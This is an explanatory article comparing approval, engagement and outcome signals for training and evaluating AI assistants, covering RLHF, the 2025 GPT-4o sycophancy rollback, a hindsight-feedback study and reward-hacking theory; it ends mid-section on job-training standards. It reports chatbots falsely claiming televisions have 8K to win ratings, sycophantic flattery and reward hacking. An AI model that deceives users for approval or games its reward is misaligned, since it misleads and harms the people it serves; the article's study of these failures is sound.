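# Verified task success and delayed outcomes as measures of AI assistants

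## What approval signals and outcome signals record

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a statistical model that produces text one piece at a time. Developers shape the model's behaviour by scoring its responses and adjusting it to produce responses that score higher. They also score finished models to decide which version to release. The source of the scores therefore strongly affects both how the model behaves and which version the public uses.

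An approval signal is a user's or rater's judgement of a response, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a preference between two answers. An engagement signal is a measure of continued use, such as session length or retention (the share of users who come back after a set time). An outcome signal records what happened in the task or the world, regardless of what anyone thought of the response. Verified task success is an outcome signal that comes at once, from checking the finished work against a known answer, a test or a required end state. Delayed outcomes, such as an exam score, a business's profit or a change to a program that the team later has to revert, take days to months to appear.

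The distinction between approval and outcome signals matters because of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A user misled by a sycophantic answer can still give it a thumbs-up, but it is much less clear that the answer can improve that user's exam score.

### Training on ratings and training on checks

The standard way to train on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, the model tries a response, receives a numerical score called the reward, and shifts towards responses that score higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The developer first trains the model to imitate good answers written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, which is far easier than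 writing an ideal answer. The developer uses these choices to build a second model, the reward model, which predicts what annotators will prefer. Finally, the developer trains the assistant by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores as the reward.

The reward model usually rests on one formula. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, and the probability that an annotator prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

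$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, an annotator is equally likely to choose either. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response about a 73% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training the reward model finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula has no separate term for truth, so accuracy raises a response's score only as far as annotators notice it and care about it.

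Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences between AI answers. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct. But the dataset stores the preference without the reason for it, and a rater who believed that Zuma was still in office could have chosen the first.

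In the last stage, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward for straying far from the starting model, because the assistant may otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model without getting better. The reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the real goal. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, as when a call centre rewards short calls and its staff hang up on customers with hard problems. Those staff have captured the metric, meaning that they have improved it through behaviour that does not serve the goal behind it.

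Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the trial and score but replaces the reward model with a verifier. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes the verifier as a program that takes the prompt and the response and returns a number, often just 0 or 1. For mathematics, the verifier compares the final answer with a known one. For code, it runs unit tests, short programs that check whether a piece of software gives the right result. If the prompt asks for a function that sorts a list, for example, the verifier runs the model's attempt on some sample lists and returns 1 if it sorts them all correctly, regardless of how friendly the accompanying explanation is.

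*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on such training, points out that flattery cannot influence a program of this kind the way it can influence a learned scorer. The book adds that the task must be checkable and that the check must match the real goal, because a model can otherwise find ways to pass without doing the work. Open-ended helpfulness is mostly not checkable, so the book accepts learned reward models there despite their drawbacks.

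Developers tend to train commercial assistants on a mixture of reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company, when choosing these signals, considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The relative weights of the signals shape the resulting model.

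### Choosing between versions

Training produces several candidate models, and developers choose among them partly by A/B testing, which randomly assigns each user to one of two versions of a product and compares the results. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so any difference in results too large to be chance must come from the versions.

*Sports Agent* (2026) compares one month of a conversational system for sports data under its old version, July 2026, with one month under its new version, October 2026. The share of users who returned exactly seven days after their first visit rose to 2.39 times its earlier level. The new version may have caused the increase, but the sporting calendar may also have contributed.

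An A/B test can show that a new version moved a metric, but not whether the metric was worth moving. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta refined the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with engagement as the stated goal. In seven-day A/B tests, seven of eight new models beat the baseline, with gains of up to 8.8% in the breadth of engagement and 19.4% in its depth. To pick training examples, the team also used models that predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would carry on chatting within ten minutes. Continued use is at least close to the purpose of a product that offers entertainment and company, but it is a less direct measure of whether an assistant helped someone who asked about a tax return or a rash.

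### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which some 500 million people used each week. The update combined several changes involving user feedback, fresher data and memory, the feature that carries information over from earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

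*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions of ChatGPT. The company kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety evaluations and A/B tested them on some users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI said its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts without live users, also generally looked good.

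The people who were uneasy had spent time talking to the model. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong the conversation and validate the user. Accounts differ on how clearly anyone identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some had only felt the model was slightly off. Three employees told the reporters that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model anyway and has said that the positive signals from users were the deciding factor.

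The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

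The A/B tests had measured approval signals (thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and preferences in side-by-side comparisons) and engagement signals (usage patterns). None of these records whether a business idea was sound or whether the user left the conversation better informed, so a model could do well on all of them by becoming better at pleasing people. OpenAI conceded that the tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that takes its title from OpenAI's post, argued that the biggest mistake was trusting evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

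The episode is only suggestive evidence about thumbs data in particular, because OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates any one of the changes. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. The reporters wrote more bluntly that training had put too much weight on the exchanges that users liked.

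Outcome signals also missed the sycophancy in this episode. OpenAI's offline evaluations covered mathematics and coding, where finished work is easy to check, and showed no problem. A model can solve equations correctly and still praise a bad business plan, which a test of the equations will not reveal. The version OpenAI returned to, GG, had gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company wanted to keep. But GG was also one of the recent updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

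In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would change when the signal is collected more than what it records, since satisfaction after a month is still the user's own judgement. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4o and claims that GPT-5 cut sycophantic replies by more than two thirds, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*.

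### Why return visits do not settle the matter

Retention seems to indicate whether an assistant is useful, because people ought to abandon a tool that keeps failing them. OpenAI made roughly this case in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). The company said it cared less about time spent than about whether users left having done what they came for. It said it also tracked whether they returned, because returning shows that the product is useful enough to come back to. The argument has some force when users can see the failure. For example, a programmer whose code keeps crashing will try another assistant.

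However, users don't see many failures, and a pleasing assistant gives them another reason to come back. HH is an example, though the employees who described its effect on daily return gave no figure. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, in which people who received sycophantic replies about personal conflicts were more inclined to use the model again. In a preprint under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) put the increase at 13%, both for people who imagined themselves in a dilemma from an online forum and read a reply to it, and for people who discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat. Participants stated these intentions right after a single session, and nobody tracked whether they did return, so the size of the effect on real retention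 is unknown. Even so, the direction of the effect makes a rise in retention ambiguous, because the assistant may have become more useful or only more agreeable.

Companies have reasons to track daily active users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned all staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A memo attached to his message set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

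### Where the user's belief enters

The table compares common signals. Its last column concerns what the user believes about the answer, which is the thing that sycophancy works on.

| Signal | Kind | Who or what produces it | When it arrives | Does the user's belief about the answer enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Approval | The user | Seconds after the response | Yes, directly |
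| Preference between two answers | Approval | A user or a paid annotator | Within minutes | Yes, or the annotator's belief does |
| Continuing the chat | Engagement | The product's log of user behaviour | Within ten minutes, as Nie and colleagues define it | Yes, through the decision to go on |
| Seven-day retention | Engagement | The product's log of user behaviour | Seven days after the first visit | Yes, through the decision to return |
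| Kept edits | Outcome in name | The user, who leaves a suggested change in place | Minutes to weeks | Yes: people keep what they think is right |
| Reopened support tickets | Outcome in name | The customer, who reports the problem again | Days to weeks | Yes: people reopen only what they think is unsolved |
| Passed tests | Verified task success | A program that runs the finished work | Seconds to minutes | No, unless the user's mistake is in the test |
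| Exam score | Delayed outcome | An examiner with a marking scheme | Weeks to months | Only through what the student learns and writes |
| Profit | Delayed outcome | The firm's sales and costs | Months | Only through whether the owner acts on the advice |

Kept edits and reopened tickets depend on what the user believes, although they look like outcomes because they record what people did rather than what they said in a rating. Someone who wrongly thinks a rewritten contract clause is sound will keep it, and the log will count a success. A customer who has accepted a false explanation, such as that her own router is at fault, has no reason to reopen the ticket. A later contract failure or dropped connection affects these signals only if it happens before measurement ends and the user links it to the assistant.

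Belief also affects exam scores and profits, but a mistaken belief lowers them. A student who trusts a wrong explanation of photosynthesis writes it in the exam and loses the mark. A shopkeeper who raises prices on plausible but bad advice will tend to see profits fall, though other influences may hide the effect. A persuasive error therefore raises the kept-edits figure but lowers the exam score. When choosing a signal to check approval against, whether such errors lower it matters more than how late it arrives.

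Test results are independent of the user's beliefs only to the extent that the tests are. If a user misremembers a tax rate and asks for both a tax calculator and tests for it, the program can pass every test and still compute the wrong tax.

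## The case for judging assistants by outcomes

People who ask a chatbot which laptop to buy usually rate the answer before the laptop arrives. Their rating depends on how they expect the purchase to turn out, and much of the information behind that expectation came from the chatbot. The chatbot can therefore earn a better rating either by recommending a better laptop or by making the same laptop sound better. Its description can't change how long the battery lasts during the buyer's first month of use.

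Supporters of outcome signals argue that an assistant's words can shift a prediction of consequences but not a consequence that someone has already observed. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make this argument most precisely in *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the method they propose in place of ordinary RLHF. They argue that a reply's value often depends on what the user goes on to do and what comes of it, and even a careful rater has to guess both. Training on such guesses rewards the assistant for making people optimistic, whether or not they have reason to be.

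Lang and colleagues showed in 2024 that RLHF can encourage deception when raters do not see everything that matters in an exchange. Liang and colleagues raise the same concern about what happens after the exchange, which no rater can see in advance.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

The formal argument divides time at the end of the conversation, which it labels step $k$. Up to then the user talks to the assistant, and for the next $N$ steps the user acts. The quantity that matters is the user's utility over the second period:

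$$U=\gamma^{k}r_k+\gamma^{k+1}r_{k+1}+\dots+\gamma^{k+N}r_{k+N}$$

At each step $t$, the world is in some state and the user takes an action. A trajectory is the sequence of these states and actions. The score $r_t$ is how good the state and action at step $t$ are given the user's preferences, which the assistant does not know at the start. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less.

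Since events can unfold in many ways, the argument uses expected utility, $EU(s,z)$, the average of $U$ over the possible trajectories. Here $s$ is the true state of the world when the conversation ends, including facts such as the resolution of a television on sale, and $z$ is the user's internal state at that moment (beliefs, mood and attention). The internal state matters because it determines what the user does next.

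A rating on the spot stands in for the foresight value:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\sum_{s} b(s\mid z)\,EU(s,z)$$

Here $b(s\mid z)$ is the probability the user assigns, after the conversation, to the world being in state $s$. The sum averages the results over all possible states, weighting each by this probability.

The hindsight value changes only the source of those probabilities:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}=\sum_{s} P(s\mid w)\,EU(s,z)$$

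$P$ is the forecast of a world model, a system that predicts what is true and what will happen. $w$ is the world model's internal state. The forecast must not depend on what the assistant told the user. If the world model is a language model, the developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

The foresight value depends on the user's internal state in two ways, through what the user believes about the world and through what the user does. An assistant can therefore raise the foresight value without improving anything, by persuading the user that the television is better than it is. The hindsight value depends on the internal state only through the user's actions, so persuasion helps the assistant's score only if it leads the user to do something that turns out well. A false claim that leads to a bad purchase lowers the score.

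This works even if the world model is inaccurate. A poor model will score some advice wrongly, but its errors do not grow when the assistant exaggerates, so exaggerating does not raise the score. Training could still favour kinds of advice that the world model consistently overrates, which would be a form of reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward).

The simplest way to obtain hindsight is to wait, and a conference abstract of *RLHS* describes the benefit of "simply delaying human feedback". But waiting is slow, and letting people act on bad advice to see the results raises ethical problems. The full method therefore simulates the user's decision and its result, and the rater sees that result before making a judgement.

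How far ahead the rater has to see depends on the discount factor. If $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible scores at a single step, then comparing two assistants over $N$ steps misstates their true difference in utility by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and scores between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 10. Without hindsight ($N=0$, which corresponds to ordinary RLHF), the error can be as large as 9, nearly the whole range. With 20 steps of hindsight, the largest possible error falls to about 1.1, and with 50 steps to about 0.05. Liang and colleagues conclude that with enough hindsight, a rater's choices can get arbitrarily close to those of someone who could see the entire future.

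That conclusion assumes that the rater judges the observed results by the user's real preferences, with at most random errors, and that those preferences stay fixed. The proof doesn't cover an assistant that gradually changes what its user wants or how its user understands what happened.

### The customer who needs an 8K television

Liang and colleagues test the idea on chatbots that advise shoppers. A customer chooses among three products with one absolute requirement. The chatbot can see a table of each product's features, but the customer cannot and has to ask. The customer's true utility follows a short rule:

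- 0 for buying nothing;
- −1 for buying an item that fails the requirement;
- for buying an item that meets it, the lowest price among the suitable items divided by the price the customer paid.

In one case, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three available has it. Every purchase scores −1, so the best possible score is 0, for buying nothing.

Suppose the chatbot falsely claims that one television has 8K, and the customer ends up 95% sure of it (an invented figure) and thinks it the cheapest suitable option. The customer's forecast for buying it is $0.95\times1+0.05\times(-1)=0.90$. If the chatbot instead admits that nothing in the shop will do, the customer forecasts 0. Judged at the end of the conversation, the lie scores 0.90 higher than the honest answer. Once the television arrives without 8K, the purchase scores −1, which is one point lower than the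 honest answer.

In the experiment, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely told the customer that Options A and C had 8K resolution, while the one trained with hindsight said that none of the options had it.

This is a hard case for approval because the honest answer is disappointing. But the same problem appeared when an honest answer could recommend a suitable product. In another exchange, Option A cost \$1,860 and Option C cost \$1,438, and both had 8K. Option B cost \$1,010, and its listing gave no resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended B as the cheapest 8K set, and the simulated customer bought it. The one trained with hindsight correctly identified C as the cheapest option confirmed to have 8K. Buying C scores $1438/1438=1$, while buying A would have scored $1438/1860$, or about 0.77.

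### Training with simulated customers

Liang and colleagues trained the chatbots using a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, as both the customer and the world model. The simulated customer talked to chatbots from two imaginary shops, decided what to buy, and judged which shop had served it better. With immediate feedback, it based this judgment on the conversation alone. With partial hindsight, it first received information about some of the consequences, such as whether the item it had bought met the requirement. Oracle hindsight revealed everything. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

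The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, a small open model with about seven billion parameters. PPO (proximal policy optimization) follows the usual RLHF sequence with a reward model. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the chatbot directly on a fixed set of comparisons. The experimenters rescaled satisfaction to the same −1 to 1 range as utility.

| Training method | Feedback | Average satisfaction | Average true utility |
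|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, large world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, chatbot's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight, large world model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only a failed purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked what they needed. Nearly all of them were delighted with the service. Satisfaction rose and utility fell during training, as Goodhart's law predicts. PPO also did more damage than DPO when both used immediate feedback. Hindsight still helped when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, which supports the claim that hindsight works even with a fairly poor world model.

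Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses with the newer Llama-3-8B. The training also had some effect on questions unrelated to shopping. On part of TrustLLM, a set of tests of trustworthiness, the average score for avoiding invented facts was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight. Sycophancy, measured by how far answers shift with the user's stated preferences, changed less. It was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training with hindsight.

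Partial hindsight did not always produce honesty, because hindsight removes the reward for a lie only if the rater sees the harm the lie did. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for \$950 and Option B had them for \$770, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only A met the requirement, and the customer chose A. Such a buyer would later find that the racks adjust but would not learn that a cheaper machine had them too. The purchase scores $770/950$, or about 0.81, so the false statement still led to a fairly good result.

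### The study with real people

Simulated customers may not rate as people do, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people in the United States through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Each person had one of ten shopping tasks and a randomly assigned chatbot. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight.

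Participants received a requirement, asked about the feature or the price, and then bought an item or left. They rated the service immediately. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. This second score is a hindsight rating, given after the rater has seen the consequences of following the advice. Finally, buyers chose to keep the item or return it, and the study counted a return as regret.

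| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings differ by only 0.05, a gap that chance alone would often produce with about 100 people per chatbot and ratings that typically varied by about a point. A company that compared the two chatbots only on these ratings would have had no reason to prefer either, and might have released the one that left its customers worse off. The differences in the other three rows are far too large to be due to chance.

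Among people who used the chatbot trained with hindsight, however, those who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to get better results. Among users of the other chatbot, the study found no significant relation between the two. This fits well with the theory that a customer's first impression carries some information about an honest adviser, and that training on first impressions can destroy that information.

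It is uncertain how far these results apply to commercial assistants. Both chatbots were small by the standards of 2026. The experiment also shows the effect of training on approval alone, whereas companies such as OpenAI combine approval with signals for correctness and safety. The training feedback came from a language model. In a separate check, this model picked the same shop as a majority of people in all ten scenarios tested, but ten is a small number, and a comparison with the majority doesn't show how many people disagreed.

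The human study was also simplified. Participants chose from a short menu of questions and received replies the researchers had generated beforehand, so they couldn't challenge the chatbot on a doubtful claim. The typical session lasted about five minutes, and the purchase was imaginary. The outcome was unusually easy to judge because the experimenters told buyers whether the item met the requirement. People who get advice about a career or a marriage have to work out for themselves whether things went well and whether the advice made a difference.

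The hindsight rating, like the long-term satisfaction that OpenAI promised to weigh, is still the user's own judgement, and an assistant that keeps talking to the user after the purchase can influence it. True utility and returns are closer to outcome signals, and they improved too. Their improvement is a stronger reason to think that training with hindsight made the advice better rather than only pleasing users later.

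### Rewards from the environment

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton reach a similar position for a different reason. Their main concern is that human judgement limits how good an AI system can become. Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which mastered board games through reinforcement learning, and Sutton co-wrote the field's standard textbook.

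Silver and Sutton use the term "prejudgement" for the usual practice, in which an expert judges a system's proposal before anyone has tried it. A system trained this way cannot find better strategies whose value the expert doesn't recognise, because the expert will mark them down. Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards instead, which are signals from the environment after the system has acted. For example, a health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's could be the student's exam results.

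People's reports can also count as grounded when they describe what the assistant's advice led to, such as whether a cake was tasty or how much a headache hurts. An expert who predicts from the recipe that the cake will be good is prejudging it. Liang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between foresight and hindsight, although Silver and Sutton are more interested in discovering better recipes than in preventing flattery.

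Their best evidence comes from games and mathematics. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a system that checks each step. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But success is clearly defined in both board games and formal proofs. Silver and Sutton accept that earlier systems did not extend to open-ended problems where the right reward is unclear. They expect richer access to the world to make this possible now, but the health assistant and language tutor they describe are still only proposals.

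A health assistant rewarded only for step counts would be a poor one, so they propose a reward that adapts to the user. A neural network would take in the assistant's interactions with the user and the world, and output the reward as a single number. If the user asked to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user asked to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. The user's feedback, including their satisfaction, would then adjust the network over time. User approval would therefore help decide which measurements count, rather than score each response.

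Silver and Sutton regard this as a safety feature, since signs of human concern could lead to a badly chosen reward being corrected before it did serious harm, but they add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". The correction works when people notice that something is wrong. Users who have come to believe a flattering account of their own progress will not complain, and their satisfaction, measured at the top level, could then allow the flattery to continue. Silver and Sutton's list of grounded signals includes likes and visits as well as profit, exam results and error rates. Likes and visits come from the environment, but they measure approval and engagement, and a sycophantic assistant can raise both. A signal can therefore be grounded in their sense and still fail to detect sycophancy.

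### Following up on advice about life

Much of what people bring to assistants doesn't end in a test that measures success. In *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) discuss relationships, moral dilemmas, self-improvement and hard decisions. They argue that providers should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that aims for long-term well-being instead of approval of the next reply. They accept immediate preference as the target for coding, summaries and similar work.

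Their model of good help is a mentor or therapist whom people trust because they will sometimes say unwelcome things. One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply the first time. After several weeks of such replies, the user may have put off an honest look at the situation. Rating any single reply would not reveal this problem, so a useful measure has to cover the whole series of conversations.

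In its abstract on the conference's website, *Position* calls for measuring "sustained goal attainment and reduced regret" longitudinally, by following the same people over time. In the full paper, Anderson and colleagues suggest contacting users, with their consent, days or weeks after a conversation. Providers would first use the answers to evaluate the assistant, and would train on them only after checking that they measure what they should. Established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, are available for studies of whole groups.

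They also describe three ways to turn such measures into training signals, at very different costs:

- **Markers in single replies.** A reply could earn credit for helping the user to live with uncertainty or to consider another person's point of view. Researchers would first have to show that these markers go with better results later.
- **Predicted outcomes.** A model could learn to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out from its first part, and so provide a reward before the outcome is known.
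- **Comparison of whole histories.** Training could favour series of conversations that end in less regret or greater clarity. This is the most direct approach and the most expensive, because someone has to collect the outcomes.

Anderson and colleagues argue for such a model but do not train or test one, so their claims about what it would achieve remain open. They concede much of the complaint that follow-ups would be noisy, biased and intrusive, and call for minimal data, collected with consent. They add that companies already optimise for retention and engagement, which can also affect people's lives over the long run, and that nobody audits those effects. This is a fair reply to anyone who regards current practice as neutral, but it does not show that a follow-up survey would be accurate enough to train on.

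Regret and clarity are also self-reported. The paper describes people whose conversations with a chatbot drew them into delusions over days or weeks while it kept encouraging them. Users surveyed during such an episode might well report high clarity and no regret. Progress towards a goal is a safer measure if someone can check it, for instance by counting job applications or days without a cigarette.

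### Where the three programmes differ

Suppose the owner of a bakery asks an assistant whether to borrow \$40,000 to open a second shop.

In Liang and colleagues' method, a world model would simulate what happens if the owner follows the advice, and a rater would judge the advice after seeing the simulated result. This could happen during training, before any real baker took out a loan. The method's value would depend on whether the model could forecast how a bakery would do, which is much harder than reporting whether a television has 8K resolution.

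Silver and Sutton would use the real shop's sales and costs. These figures would take months to arrive, but they would not depend on a world model's predictions, and they could show that an unusual plan worked even though every expert had rejected it. Anderson and colleagues would instead ask the owner about progress and regret weeks or months later.

The three could disagree about the same advice. If the second shop loses money while the assistant keeps telling the owner that the failure was a valuable lesson, the accounts will show the loss, but the owner may report no regret. If the shop makes a profit but the owner now works 80 hours a week and hardly sees the children, the accounts will show a success, and probably only asking the owner will reveal the harm. Silver and Sutton could respond by adding sleep or free time to the reward when the owner complains, but their assistant would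 then again depend partly on what its user says.

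## Two objections to relying on outcomes

Critics of outcome signals raise two objections based on cases like the profitable bakery with an exhausted owner. The proxy objection is that an outcome metric is just another stand-in for what matters. An assistant that gains nothing by misleading its user can still gain by satisfying a flawed checker, which is the program, person or model that decides whether a task succeeded. The autonomy objection is that outcomes leave out things users value, and that an assistant built to produce good outcomes may override its users' wishes. This objection would apply even if the checker never made a mistake.

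### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy could make things worse by the true standard. In their terms, a policy $\pi$ is a complete rule for how a system behaves, and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward it earns on average. A proxy is hackable if the system has two policies available, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

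$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi')<J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

A proxy is hackable if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the score but does harm. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a developer can maximize the score without making things worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores more than cleaning the other two rooms (1 point against 0) but is worth less to the owner (1 point against 2).

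Even the safe proxy becomes unsafe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom scores 2 and is worth 2. Suppose the robot instead cleans the whole house with probability 5/6 and otherwise does nothing. This policy is better, since it is worth $\tfrac56\times3=2.5$ on average, but its average proxy score is lower, at $\tfrac56\times2\approx1.67$.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for environments with finitely many states and actions. If the system can choose among all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum. An exam would be an unhackable measure of a tutor only if it ranked every possible way of teaching exactly by how much students really learn, which no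 exam can do.

The result is less bleak for a finite list of policies, such as five finished models from which a company will release one. In that case, an informative unhackable proxy always exists, but the company's own test may not be one.

The theorem shows that harm is possible, but not that it is likely. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict because it counts pairs of policies that would never arise in training. For example, a score for clean dishes would count as hackable because a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but this is not a practical concern. The theorem also applies to both thumbs-up clicks and exam scores, so it supports the proxy objection only against the view that moving from approval to outcomes removes the problem altogether.

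### Paying for the part that can be measured

Economists reached a related conclusion about employees three decades earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom asked why so many firms pay fixed wages instead of rewarding measured results. They assumed that most jobs contain several tasks, some much easier to measure than others, whereas earlier theory treated a job as a single task.

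In a version of their model with one measure, a worker chooses a set of efforts $t$ and receives a fixed sum $\beta$ plus $\alpha$ for each unit of the measured result. The job is then worth

$$\alpha\,\mu(t)+\beta-C(t)-\tfrac12 r\alpha^2\sigma^2$$

to the worker. Here $\mu(t)$ is the measured result to be expected from those efforts, and $C(t)$ is what the efforts cost the worker personally. The last term is the burden of uncertain pay, which grows with the worker's dislike of risk, $r$, and with the random error in the measure, $\sigma^2$. Raising $\alpha$ makes the measured task more attractive. If the tasks compete for the worker's time and attention, it also makes the others less attractive.

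A small invented case shows the effect. A tutor spends $a$ hours a week drilling a student on past exam papers and $b$ hours explaining the subject. Each hour of drilling adds one point to the test score, and explaining adds nothing to it. The tutor enjoys both activities but gets tired, and earns a bonus of $p$ per point. Leaving out risk and the fixed wage, the tutor chooses $a$ and $b$ to maximise

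$$p\,a+6(a+b)-\tfrac12\left(a^2+b^2+ab\right)$$

The best choice is $a=4+\tfrac43p$ and $b=4-\tfrac23p$. The last two columns of the table give the student's real progress under two assumptions. One is that drilling and explanation reinforce each other but can partly substitute for each other, so progress is $\sqrt{ab}$. The other is that whichever is scarcer limits progress.

| Bonus per point | Hours of drilling (and test points) | Hours of explaining | Progress if $\sqrt{ab}$ | Progress if the scarcer limits it |
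|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 4.24 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 4.00 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test score triples from top to bottom while real progress falls to zero. Under the first assumption, a small bonus helps because the tutor works more hours in total. Under the second, any bonus is harmful and a fixed wage is best. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when good, objective measures of output exist and the worker responds strongly to incentives. In general, the harder it is to measure a worker's other duties, the weaker the incentive should be for the duty that is easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention the dispute over paying teachers by test scores, in which opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

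An AI model has no wage and does not get tired, so the comparison is imperfect. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their argument requires tasks to compete with each other but doesn't depend on dislike of risk. A coding assistant can often write a program that passes its tests and also explain it well. But goals can conflict, for instance when asking the user a clarifying question would be helpful but would make the assistant less likely to finish within a set number of steps. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether rewarding the measured part of an assistant's work makes the rest worse.

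### The job-training standards

The best-documented human precedent is the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), a 1982 United States law that set up a training programme for poor people. More than 620 local centres ran the programme, with wide freedom over whom to admit and how to train them. The Department of Labor judged the centres by results. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) describes the core measures as the share of trainees in work and the average wage of those who had found work, recorded when a trainee left the programme or 13 weeks later. A centre that did well could receive an extra 20 to 30% of its regular budget, depending on the state.

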